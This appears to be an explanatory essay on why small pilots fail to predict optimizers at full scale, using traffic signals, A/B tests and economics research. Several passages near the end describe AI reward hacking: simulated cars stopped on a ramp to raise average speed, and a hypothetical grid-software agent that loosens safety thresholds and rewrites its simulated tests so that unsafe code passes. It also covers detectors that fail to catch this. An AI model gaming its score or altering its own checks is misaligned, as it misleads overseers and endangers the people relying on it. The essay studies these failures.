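# Why a small pilot can fail to predict how an optimizer behaves at full scale

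## What does a pilot measure, and what does full deployment depend on?

A pilot is a trial of something new on a small share of the people, places, money or time that it would eventually reach. Cities pilot traffic systems, and hospitals pilot diagnostic software. Internet companies constantly run pilots called A/B tests, in which some randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. A pilot is cheap and limits the harm if the new system turns out badly, but it is often a poor forecast of what happens once everyone has the new system.

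Forecasting is even harder when the system being tested is an optimizer, a system that chooses actions to raise a measured score. Examples include traffic-signal controllers, trading algorithms, recommenders and trained AI models.

Suppose a city has 600 signalled junctions, all running on fixed timetables. It fits nine of them with a controller that uses detectors under the road to adjust the green lights and minimize waiting time at those detectors. (Pittsburgh's trial of adaptive signals also began with nine junctions.) The true objective is what the people deploying the system want, whether or not anybody measures it. Here, they want residents, including those on foot and on buses, to get about quickly and safely. The seconds saved at the detectors are a proxy, the measured score that the optimizer raises in place of the true objective. This proxy leaves out the extra time a pedestrian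 waits so that cars can wait less. The rollout share, p, is the fraction of the whole system under the new optimizer, which here is 9/600 = 0.015.

### The number the city needs

Let Y(p) be the average outcome across all 600 junctions at rollout share p, measured here in seconds of delay per vehicle. The city will end up with the controller everywhere or nowhere, so its decision depends on the full-deployment effect, Y(1) − Y(0). *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) calls this quantity the total treatment effect. It notes that the effect matters most when a decision maker must either adopt a change entirely or keep the status quo, as when LinkedIn chooses a single algorithm for its news feed.

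The city can measure Y(0) before it starts, but it can't measure Y(1) without deploying everywhere. Measuring Y(0.015) helps very little, because if nine junctions each save 15 seconds, the average over all 600 falls by less than a quarter of a second, which a week of rain would hide. So a pilot compares treated junctions with untreated ones. T(p) is the average delay at the treated junctions, and U(p) is the average at the untreated junctions used for comparison. The pilot measures T(0.015) − U(0.015), but the decision about full deployment depends on T(1) − U(0).

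Suppose the delay is 60 seconds at every junction under the old timetables. During the pilot, it falls to 45 seconds at the nine pilot junctions and rises to 62 at the neighbouring ones, because cars reach them in larger bunches. The engineers compare the two groups and report a gain of 17 seconds. The city then equips all 600 junctions, and the delay settles at 54 seconds, a gain of 6. The pilot overstated the gain by 11 seconds, 9 because the controller performed worse when every junction used it than when only the pilot junctions did, and 2 because the pilot had increased the delay at the junctions used for comparison.

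A result in statistics puts this more generally. Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, consider a trial that assigns each unit to treatment independently with probability p. They separate the direct effect, which a unit's treatment has on that unit, from the indirect effect, which it has on all the others, and prove that the two add up to the effect of raising the treated share by a tiny amount. That sum is the slope of Y at p. The full-deployment effect is the slope accumulated over the whole range:

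Y(1) − Y(0) = ∫₀¹ [direct(p) + indirect(p)] dp

Comparing treated with untreated units estimates only the direct effect at one small p. If the indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is the same at every p, then Y is a straight line in p and the pilot's estimate is correct. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the indirect effect and uses the direct effect at a small p in place of its value at larger p.

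### Five assumptions

The engineers' figure of 17 seconds is a sound forecast only if the nine junctions represent the other 591, both in their traffic and in the conditions of the trial. If the engineers choose the most congested junctions, they will find savings that junctions in a quiet suburb cannot match. If they choose them after an unusually bad month, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, through regression to the mean.

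There must also be no interference, meaning that one junction's delay must not depend on whether other junctions have the controller. This condition is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that SUTVA also includes a second condition, which people often forget. The treatment must have the same effect on a unit however the unit came to receive it, so that one label doesn't cover hidden "versions of treatment". This second condition will matter a good deal for optimizers.

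For a pilot to predict full deployment, there must also be no adaptation, which is when people change their behaviour in response to the deployed system. Some bus passengers might start driving if traffic flowed more smoothly through six hundred junctions, but nine are too few to change many commutes.

The optimizer must also have the same range of actions in the pilot as in full deployment. A controller with nine scattered junctions can shift green time among them, but it can't hold traffic back at the city's edge to keep the centre moving, as it could with all 600.

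Finally, the pilot has to produce enough observations to reveal rare failures. Nine junctions over 90 days supply 810 junction-days, so a fault that occurs on average once in 100,000 junction-days would have about a 0.8 percent chance of appearing in the pilot. The full system runs for 219,000 junction-days a year, so the same fault would occur about twice a year on average.

Economists who study social programmes arrived at much of this list while trying to explain "voltage drop", the tendency of a programme's measured effect to shrink when governments expand it. *What Can We Learn From Experiments?* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2017) groups the threats under statistical inference, the population and the situation. First, a chance result can be mistaken for a real effect. Second, the families who expect to gain most are the most likely to volunteer for a trial. Third, when the programme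 expands, hired administrators replace the keen graduate students who ran the small study, and they have less reason to follow the protocol.

*An Economic Framework of Scaling*, from Suskind's TMW Center at the University of Chicago, gives the framework four categories, while *The Science of Using Science* (Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind, 2019) has three. The extra category covers spillover and general equilibrium effects. (A general equilibrium effect is a change in prices or wages that occurs when many people do the same thing.) The difference is mostly in classification, since the 2019 work puts network effects, along with the costs of growing, in its "situation" group.

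*From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee et al., 2017) lists six challenges in scaling up from a pilot. Two of them, market equilibrium effects and spillovers, are effects that participants have on everyone else. Political reactions are the support or resistance that a programme attracts only once it is large enough to notice. Context dependence means that a result from one place may not hold in another. Randomization or site-selection bias arises because the organizations and places that agree to an experiment are unusual. Piloting bias arises because a large bureaucracy rarely delivers a programme as carefully as the small team that tested it.

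| Assumption | What breaks it | Four threats (TMW Center) | Six challenges (Banerjee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative units and conditions | Luck and selection | Statistical inference; population; situation | Context dependence; site-selection bias; piloting bias |
| No interference | Effects between the units treated | Spillover and general equilibrium effects | Market equilibrium effects; spillovers |
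| No adaptation | People's responses to the system | Partly under situation | Political reactions |
| Same range of actions | Control over more variables | No entry | No entry |
| Enough observations | Failures too rare for a small test | No entry | No entry |

The matching is approximate because the economists' categories overlap. Some cells are empty because the programmes economists study, such as reading programmes, do not develop new strategies when they expand to a thousand schools.

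### What an optimizer adds

A fixed treatment stays the same when it is given to more people, but its results can change. *Will It Scale?* (Al-Ubaydli and List, Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) describes an experiment in Seattle in which Uber gave some riders a coupon for $5 off. Those riders took enough extra trips to pay for the discount. When Uber offered the same coupon to a larger group, there were too few drivers, fares and waiting times rose, and overall demand fell.

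Social programmes also change as they grow. After a successful experiment with small classes, Tennessee gave its poorest school districts money to shrink theirs, but average class size only fell from 26 to 25. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues cite this as a case of entirely the wrong programme going to scale. This kind of change happens when people deliver less than the design called for, whereas an optimizer can change even when everyone follows the design exactly, because a different action earns a higher score at full scale.

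New data are one source of such change. For medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguishes between "locked" and adaptive algorithms. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan could produce different outputs before and after an update. Locking prevents changes from learning, but a locked traffic signal controller still takes new actions when deployment brings traffic patterns that were absent from the pilot.

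For systems that keep learning, a pilot and a full deployment are in effect two versions of the treatment. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) make this point about recommenders in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. A user's experience depends on both the algorithm and the data that trained it, and in an ordinary A/B test both algorithms train on the same pool of data. Their field evidence comes from a global recommender, where experimenters assigned whole countries to either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. Users in countries that kept the old algorithm also engaged more with that content, because the old algorithm was learning from data generated under the new one. The increase was larger in countries whose earlier viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries.

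*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that pooling data in an A/B test can even make the worse algorithm win. The paper models a recommender as a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") whose payoffs it has to learn. It measures the algorithm's regret, the total payoff lost by not always choosing the best arm. A greedy algorithm always takes the arm with the highest average so far. A few unlucky early draws can make it abandon the best arm permanently, so on its own its regret grows in proportion to the running time T. In an A/B test with pooled data, however, it can learn from a second algorithm that tries out uncertain arms. The exploring algorithm's regret grows like log T, while the greedy algorithm's regret never exceeds a constant, so the greedy algorithm wins the test. When the company deploys it to everyone,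 it no longer receives the exploring algorithm's data, and its regret again grows in proportion to T.

The reversal occurs when the worse algorithm underperforms because it explores too little. If it underperforms because it explores too much instead, Li and colleagues find that shared data do not change the ranking for the standard algorithms they analyse.

Pilots of learning systems can also understate the benefits of full deployment. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) reports changes to a recommender's ranking objectives that showed small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards. A company that routinely discounted every pilot result would have rejected some of these improvements.

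### A smaller benefit and a different behaviour

People often say that a disappointing rollout "didn't scale", which can mean either of two kinds of failure that need different remedies. In the first, the system takes much the same actions as in the pilot, but they achieve less. In the second, it takes actions that it never took in the pilot. You can't tell which kind occurred from the size of the loss. Uber's coupon went from helping to hurting, but it was a failure of the first kind because the treatment never changed.

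A traffic simulation is the standard example of changed behaviour. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AI models to drive some of the cars near a motorway on-ramp, while simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The models were rewarded for high average speed, a proxy for a true objective that included short commutes. Smaller models slowed the surrounding traffic a little and merged, but larger models stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Average speed rose because vehicles on the main road, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars. Average commute time also rose, because the cars on the ramp never finished their trips.

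Pan and colleagues varied the size of the model, not the share of traffic under its control, so their experiment is evidence about rollouts only by analogy. They tried nine proxies in four simulated settings, and more capable models did worse on the true objective with only five of them. With four of those five, the decline came as a sudden switch in behaviour, with no sign of it in the earlier trend. In an Atari game, by contrast, larger models did better on both the proxy and the true objective.

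More recent work suggests that such gaps can appear without special training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading language models with no training on the task earned high scores on the reward they could observe but fell short on safety objectives hidden from them. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. A system that behaves well in a pilot for this reason may stop behaving well once it understands the task.

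An outcome score alone can't distinguish the two kinds of failure, because it can change when the system has hardly changed. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) illustrates this for adaptive medical devices, using a model that its developers updated in steps as the patient population shifted. The model performed best at a step when the patients had become easier cases, and the study attributes that result more to the easier cases than to any improvement in the model. For the signal controller, the city can make the distinction by logging the green times the controller sets as well as the delays that follow. If the green times are similar to the pilot's but the delays are longer, the benefit has shrunk, and the city can estimate the loss by measuring how the benefit declines as p grows. If the controller has begun holding side streets on red for ten minutes, the city could not have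 predicted this by discounting the pilot's 17 seconds, because the pilot data include no ten-minute reds.

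## How much of the gap is luck and selection?

A rollout can disappoint even when the system works just as well as it did in the pilot. The pilot's figure may have been too high, either by chance or because the pilot took place in an unusually favourable location or at a favourable time. This kind of loss doesn't depend on size, so a second pilot just as small, run at other junctions in another year, would reveal it too.

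### Regression to the mean

Suppose a city tries out many changes to its traffic signals. The true effects of these changes average 2 seconds saved per vehicle, with a standard deviation of 1 second. Each pilot measures the true effect plus noise from weather, roadworks and holidays that has a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If one pilot shows a saving of 8 seconds, how much should the city expect that change to save?

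If effects and noise both follow bell curves, the best forecast is a weighted average of the pilot's result and the average for all changes. The weight on the pilot's result is the share of the variation between pilots that comes from real differences:

1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

Expected true effect = 2 + 0.2 × (8 − 2) = 3.2

The other 4.8 seconds were probably luck. A true effect of 8 seconds would lie six standard deviations above the average, so the pilot is much more likely to have been a lucky test of a fairly good change. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "regression to the mean". It also works in the other direction, so a pilot that shows a loss of 2 seconds implies an expected true gain of 1.2 seconds. People rarely notice this second case because cities don't roll out changes that failed their pilots.

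How much to discount a pilot result depends on the noise and on how much true effects vary. Four times as much data would halve the noise and raise the forecast for a pilot result of 8 from 3.2 to 5. If the noise stayed the same but the true effects had a standard deviation of 3, the forecast would be about 6.2.

Picking the best of several pilots makes the overstatement worse. A pilot chosen at random is correct on average, but the best of 20 will show a saving of about 6.2 seconds when its true saving averages only 2.8. With 100 pilots, the best will show about 7.6 seconds, and its true saving will average 3.1. The city should still choose the best of the 20, since 2.8 seconds is more than the 2 it would get on average from a random pick, but it shouldn't expect 6.2. Engineers face the same problem when they tune an optimizer by trying many settings and keeping the one that scores highest,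 often from far more than 100 candidates.

### Publication as a filter

Published results are also selected for success, partly because researchers often don't write up trials that found nothing. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) estimated how much this matters for nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. They obtained the records of every trial that two "nudge units" had run for US federal agencies and local governments since 2015. The 126 trials that met their criteria covered 23 million people. They compared these with 74 nudges from 26 published papers. The published nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, against 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

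The median published nudge reached 484 people, compared with 10,006 for the nudge units. In the smaller published trials, researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 6.3 points, which implies that an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points could reach significance only if its estimated effect was about three times too large.

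The published results show signs of such a filter. Papers whose best result fell just above the significance threshold outnumbered those just below it by more than four to one. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to be published, and that without this selection the published average would have been 3.9 points. That accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges, since academics more often approached people in person while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

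The percentage is uncertain. The corrected average of 3.9 has a standard error of 1.9, and in an earlier version of the same study, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) concluded that publication bias could account for the whole difference. Some of the published results were also wrong. In *Meaningless Means #2*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) traced the three largest effects to one study of organic bananas in a Swedish supermarket, which used the previous week's sales instead of a randomized control group. After dropping the problematic studies, DellaVigna and Linos recalculated the published average as 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge units' figure.

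The nudge units did not repeat the published nudges, either, so nobody followed a particular nudge from a small trial to a large one. The comparison shows how badly someone relying on the journals would have forecast the government trials. In DellaVigna and Linos's survey, the median academic predicted an effect of 4 points for the nudge units, while the median practitioner predicted 1.95.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues against applying one standard discount to pilot results. It describes a reanalysis of the wider nudge literature that corrected for publication bias and found an average effect of almost exactly zero, but it objects that hundreds of studies with different methods, outcomes and populations can't all share one effect. Regression to the mean supports this objection, because the right discount for a pilot depends on the spread of true effects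 as well as their average.

### Favourable places

More data reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the pilot sites are unusual. Opower worked with electricity utilities to mail households a report comparing their consumption with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 randomized trials of these reports, with 8.6 million American households. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent at the first ten sites, which had 508,000 households in total, and by an average of 1.26 percent at the next 101.

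The samples were too large for chance to explain much of that difference, and the reports hardly varied from site to site. But the early sites were unlike the later ones. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were keener to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities began with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and added other customers later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait for results from elsewhere, and the reports had smaller effects on their customers.

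Allcott also tested whether an analyst with detailed data on the first ten sites could have predicted the lower figure. Two standard methods of adjusting for household characteristics overshot by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. The second did worse than no adjustment. Later sites had more homes with electric heating, which tend to save more, so the adjustment raised the forecast when it should have lowered it. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

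The pattern began before Opower's first ten sites. The academic experiment that established the idea used door-hangers at about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. Its effects were three to six times larger than those at the ten Opower sites.

Allcott also recounts a more worrying example from medicine. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The trials succeeded and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients there.

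### When place explains only part of the loss

In northern Bangladesh, a programme called No Lean Season lent poor rural households about $12, enough for one person to take a bus and look for work elsewhere in the hungry months before the harvest. In pilots in 2008 and 2014, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points. The programme then grew to about 150,000 households a year. *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022) found that the effect had dropped to 6 points.

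Luck is a poor explanation for the gap, because the second pilot had already confirmed the first. Location explains more of it. In 2018, the loan offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the two original districts but not at all in the six new ones, although the new districts were nearby and their residents had similar incomes, schooling and histories of migration. Even the 12-point increase was far below the increases in the pilots. To check whether the extra migrants were competing for the same jobs, the researchers left single villages without loans in areas where other villages received them. Competition would have reduced migration from those villages, but it rose slightly, if it changed at all. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that new regions and spillovers together explain at most a third of the decline.

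They attribute most of the rest of the gap to delegation. In a later draft, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) report that the lender judged its loan officers by the number of loans they made. A household that already planned to send a migrant was likely to accept a loan, while one that needed persuading might refuse. The pilots were small enough for staff to reach every household. At scale, each officer had many more households to cover and had to choose among them. The researchers estimate that outreach was nearly twice as strong towards households that would have sent a migrant anyway as towards those the loan would have persuaded.

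The evidence for this account is indirect because it relies on which households remembered an offer, and the researchers could not match those answers to the lender's records. Both drafts are also marked preliminary. In the records, about 41 percent of eligible households migrated with a loan in 2018, the same as in 2008, even though the programme was now causing roughly half as much extra migration. A manager who used only the number of loans to migrants as a proxy for the programme's effect would have thought it was working as well as ever.

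### Favourable moments

Banks and asset managers sell rule-based trading strategies using backtests, which calculate what the rules would have earned at past prices. A backtest is a pilot without real money. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) compares backtests with live results for 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, using data supplied by Liu's employer, an asset manager. Liu rescaled the returns to the same volatility to make the strategies comparable. The average annual return fell from 3.6 percent in the six months before launch to 1.5 percent in the six months after. Over twelve-month windows, it fell from 4.1 to 1.0 percent.

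These are falls of 2.1 and 3.1 percentage points before trading costs, so they don't include the cost of market impact, the price movement caused by a trader's own orders. On average, strategies also did not decline more when institutions launched many similar ones in the same year, as they might have if they were crowding one another out.

Liu attributes most of the fall to timing. Strategies of the same type tend to rise and fall together, and a backtest that ends after a good run makes the whole type look better than it is. Liu sorted strategies by how well their type had been doing before launch. Over the following year, the fifth whose types had done worst improved by about 0.8 points, and the fifth whose types had done best lost about 4.5. Measured against other strategies of the same type, the average decline was only 1.3 points, although that comparison doesn't adjust returns for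 volatility.

Luck also contributed to the gap. Strategies with higher backtested returns fell further, by about 0.80 points for each extra point. Liu simulated what chance alone would produce and got 0.70 to 0.74 points, so regression to the mean accounts for roughly nine-tenths of that tendency.

The timing explanation has some weaknesses. Liu defines the decline as the live return minus the backtested return, and the main regression has a positive coefficient on hot conditions. Taken literally, this means strategies launched in hot periods lost less relative to their peers, but Liu interprets it as a larger loss. Liu also found that strategies were not at their three-year peaks when they launched. A record that looks good throughout and drops at launch could also come from overfitting, in which designers try many rules and keep those that happen to fit past prices. Overfitting and good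 timing are both forms of selection that happen before live trading begins.

### The claim that 50 to 90 percent of results weaken

The economist John List, who helped develop the idea of voltage drop, gives a much broader figure in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (2026). He writes that by one estimate 50 to 90 percent of results lose voltage at scale, in fields from software development to medicine and education. In that passage he gives no data or method for the estimate and cites only his own 2022 book, *The Voltage Effect*.

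Even if the range is correct, it isn't evidence that scaling up weakens effects. Suppose full deployment never weakens an effect and nobody selects which pilots to expand. Noise would still make about half of all pilots overstate the true effect, so about half would "lose voltage". Now suppose scale still does no harm, but the city in the traffic signal example expands only the changes whose pilots showed a saving of at least 4 seconds. More than 96 percent of those pilots would overstate the true effect.

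Counting declines also ignores their size. A programme that slips from 1.7 to 1.6 percent counts the same as one that falls from 40 points to 6. In Liu's data, 56 percent of strategies declined relative to their peers, which is not far from half, yet the average loss was large enough to matter to an investor.

### What to rule out before blaming scale

When the signal pilot's 17-second gain shrinks to 6 at full deployment, the city should first find out how many versions the engineers tried before choosing one, and how noisy the measurements were. If 17 seconds was the best of 20 results, much of the shortfall may come from the pilot overstating the true gain. New data from the same nine junctions, collected before the rollout, would measure that overstatement better than any formula.

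To check for site selection, the city can compare the original nine junctions with the rest after deployment. If the nine still save 17 seconds and the others save 6, the engineers picked good junctions. If the nine have dropped as well, as the original districts did in Bangladesh, the choice of site can't be the whole explanation. The effect of the pilot's timing is harder to rule out, because once every junction has the controller, the city can't observe an ordinary month without it. To make that comparison, the city has to keep some junctions on the old timetables for a while.

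Evaluators also have to check that the new system is running. *Incentives, Evidence, and Reminders for Bureaucrats*, by Agte, Morales and colleagues, studied what happened after the Dominican Republic's education ministry ordered schools to adopt a programme that had succeeded in an earlier trial. Among the schools that received no extra encouragement, only 37 percent verifiably adopted it. Averaging over all those schools would have made the programme look much weaker, even if it worked perfectly in every school that used it.

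## What changes when the optimizer controls more variables?

Suppose the city has confirmed that the nine junctions are typical, that their savings hold up in new data, and that every junction is running the new software. The pilot can still mislead, because a controller with more settings to adjust has more ways to raise its score. Some of those ways may be bad for residents, and the pilot can't reveal the ones that weren't available to the controller there.

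### Sixty seconds of green

A single junction shows the problem. Each cycle has 60 seconds of green, and the old timetable gives 15 to the main road, 15 to the side road and 30 to pedestrians. Suppose the true value of a split is the sum of the square roots of the three green times, so an extra second is worth less to a group that already has many. The detectors only register cars, so the proxy is the same sum without the pedestrian term.

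During the pilot, the engineers let the controller take up to 5 seconds from pedestrians. It takes all 5 and splits them equally between the two roads. For the full rollout, the engineers remove the limit, and the controller takes all 30 seconds.

| Green seconds (main, side, pedestrians) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Old timetable: 15, 15, 30 | 7.75 | 13.22 |
| Pilot: 17.5, 17.5, 25 | 8.37 (+8.0%) | 13.37 (+1.1%) |
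| Best possible split: 20, 20, 20 | 8.94 (+15%) | 13.42 (+1.5%) |
| Free choice: 30, 30, 0 | 10.95 (+41%) | 10.95 (−17%) |

The pilot's figures are accurate, and both the proxy and true value improve. Under free choice, however, true value for the city falls by 17 percent. An engineer who assumed that true value would keep rising in step with the proxy would have forecast a gain of about 5.6 percent.

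Moving the first second from pedestrians to drivers lowers pedestrians' value by 0.09 and raises drivers' value by 0.13, a net gain. By the last second, pedestrians lose 1.00 and drivers gain only 0.09. The proxy includes only drivers' value, so the controller moves both seconds. True value peaks when each group has 20 seconds, and it falls below its starting level once pedestrians have lost about 19.

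If the controller could only divide the cars' 30 seconds between the two roads, it would change nothing, since an equal split is already best. The harm depends on it also being able to change the third variable, the pedestrians' crossing time. Real signals have minimum crossing times that would stop a controller well before it cut that time to zero, though pedestrians can still lose out, as some complained in Seattle.

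### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and a state s lists the value of each attribute. True utility U rises with every attribute. Limited resources are represented by a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a lower bound. The optimizer's proxy depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the optimizer changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. In the junction example, L is 3, J is 2, the constraint is the 60 seconds, and the lower bounds are zero.

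Their first theorem is that if this process reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. This is because if pedestrians still had one second, the controller could raise the proxy by moving that second to the main road, so the state would not be final.

This doesn't yet prove harm, since the omitted attributes might matter very little. The second theorem shows that optimizing the proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is compactness, which loosely means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every utility level, the states that satisfy the constraint and reach that level form a closed and bounded set.) Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns to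 each attribute guarantee compactness. Without compactness, there is always some incomplete proxy to which the result doesn't apply.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy can include only two of these. Whichever two the designers choose, total utility ends up below its starting level. If they choose revenue and engagement quality, total utility rises at first, so a short trial would look like a success.

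The junction doesn't quite fit the second theorem, because pedestrian green time can't fall below zero and the loss stops at 17 percent. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes the general objection that a lower bound can limit the damage or even leave people better off than before, and that the compactness condition rules out any true utility with a floor. Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The junction meets this condition, because the best possible value without pedestrian green is 10.95, compared with 13.22 under the old timetable.

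Under Neth's condition, the harm depends on how good the existing arrangement is. If the old timetable had given 54 seconds to pedestrians and 3 to each road, its true value would have been 10.81, and even a controller that took all the pedestrians' time would have been a slight improvement. The theorems also describe only where optimization ends, not how soon true utility starts to fall, so the city can't use them to determine whether its pilot stopped just before the peak or well short of it.

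Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse some remedies. If the optimizer must keep every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the proxy is a true gain, but someone has to know what the proxy omits and how to hold it steady. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always includes the attributes that would benefit most from a little more resource. This guarantees improvement for a while if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the time between revisions. At the junction, an extra second is at first worth more to drivers than to pedestrians, so the car-only proxy is the right one until all three groups have 20 seconds, and the city should stop there. Combining the two remedies, with trades only between the most and least valuable attributes at each step, leads to the best possible state.

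But as Neth points out, a city able to measure what each attribute is worth at every moment would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests the less demanding rule of stopping optimization when things seem to be getting worse. That only requires people to notice the direction of change, but they have to notice it in time.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Adding pedestrians to the proxy doesn't fully solve the problem if their weight is wrong. If the proxy counts them at half their true weight, the controller gives them under 7 seconds and true value falls by 2 percent. If it counts them at a tenth, they get 0.3 seconds and true value falls by 13 percent.

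Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies of this kind, which include every attribute but trade them off at different rates than the true objective does. In one example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such proxies still lead it to buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction altogether. Optimizing any proxy of this kind always leads to a state where no attribute can rise without another falling. The possible harm depends on how bad the worst of those states is.

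Cross and colleagues also ask whether testing could screen out dangerous proxies before deployment. Suppose developers can compare a proxy with people's values across all states of the world, and they accept it only if the two rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. When the possible states form a continuous range, a catastrophic proxy can pass any such test that permits some disagreement, however strict the test is. One such proxy matches people's values everywhere except for a very narrow spike in value around the state they consider worst. Random sampling will almost never land on the spike, but a sufficiently powerful optimizer will find it.

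This proves that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not that they are likely. The spike is artificial, and their model assigns no probabilities to the proxies that training might produce. The result is a good reason not to treat a passed test as a guarantee, but it is weak evidence about any particular system.

### Joint actions

An optimizer that controls only one unit cannot reach some harmful states. In an example from Cross and colleagues, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, and at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns. If both turn, they crash, and the value is 0. A faulty optimizer assigns the same values as people to the first three outcomes but assigns 1.0 to the crash.

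A pilot that gave this optimizer control of one switch, while staff kept the other set to straight, would go perfectly, and so would a second pilot with the switches reversed. The optimizer can cause the crash only if it controls both switches at once, so the crash would not appear in the data from either pilot, however much was collected.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nine junctions with two signal plans each have 512 combinations, while 600 junctions have more than 10^180. Most of these are harmless because distant junctions barely affect each other. The city could test all 179,700 pairs of junctions in a simulator, but that would miss any harmful action that needs three or more junctions.

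Suppose twelve roads lead into the city centre and the proxy is delay measured by detectors in the centre. If the controller holds traffic at one entrance, drivers use the other eleven and the controller gains nothing. If it controls all twelve, it can keep cars out, and delay in the centre falls while queues build up in the suburbs, beyond the detectors. If coordinating the lights saves 6 seconds per car however many entrances it controls, while blocking saves nothing with eleven entrances and 9 seconds with twelve, the controller will coordinate the lights at every stage of the rollout until it gets the twelfth entrance, then switch to blocking. An optimizer uses whichever strategy scores highest, so a strategy that scores slightly lower may never appear in the data.

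An optimizer that controls more variables may also control different kinds of variables, including the tests used to evaluate it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a proxy that rewards fewer outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could reduce them by loosening the safety thresholds. If it can change only the thresholds, its code might then fail the tests, but if it can also change the simulator, it can alter the tests so that the unsafe code passes. The variables can even include people's preferences, since a recommender that chooses most of what people watch may shift their tastes.

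### Sudden shifts in behaviour

The best-known sudden shift that Pan and colleagues found was in a traffic simulation, where cars stopped on a motorway ramp. Their other simulations covered pandemic restrictions in a city modelled on Austin, insulin doses for type 1 diabetes, and an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. Some of their proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others substituted a different goal, such as average speed for commute time, or measured the right thing in too small an area, such as only near the merge. Five proxies led to harm. Four of them produced sudden shifts, three in traffic and one in the pandemic simulation, while the harm from the fifth, in the diabetes simulation, was gradual.

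Two of the five harms are debatable. In the pandemic simulation, larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because early restrictions are politically damaging, which the proxy ignored. In the diabetes simulation, larger models reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as worse because the true objective was the cost of treatment. A later study by other researchers instead treated health as the true objective and cost as the proxy. The harm in the traffic cases is clearer, because almost nobody wants to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

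Model size measures control only indirectly, so Pan and colleagues also varied other factors separately. Their test of action precision comes closest to giving an optimizer more control. They kept the model the same size and changed how coarsely they rounded the cars' accelerations. With finer control, the proxy stayed about the same while the true objective got worse, so a city that monitored only the proxy would have missed the decline. In the pandemic simulation, more testing for infection gave the model better information, and the true objective again fell slightly while the proxy hardly moved.

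In most of the environments, the proxy and the true objective remained positively correlated even in models that were exploiting the difference between them, so a good correlation also gave little protection. Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad behaviour automatically by comparing each model's actions with those of a smaller, trusted model, but every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

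### Evidence from current models

Those experiments used small neural networks, but by 2026 the main concern had moved to language models. These models learn partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. When a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted, researchers call it reward hacking.

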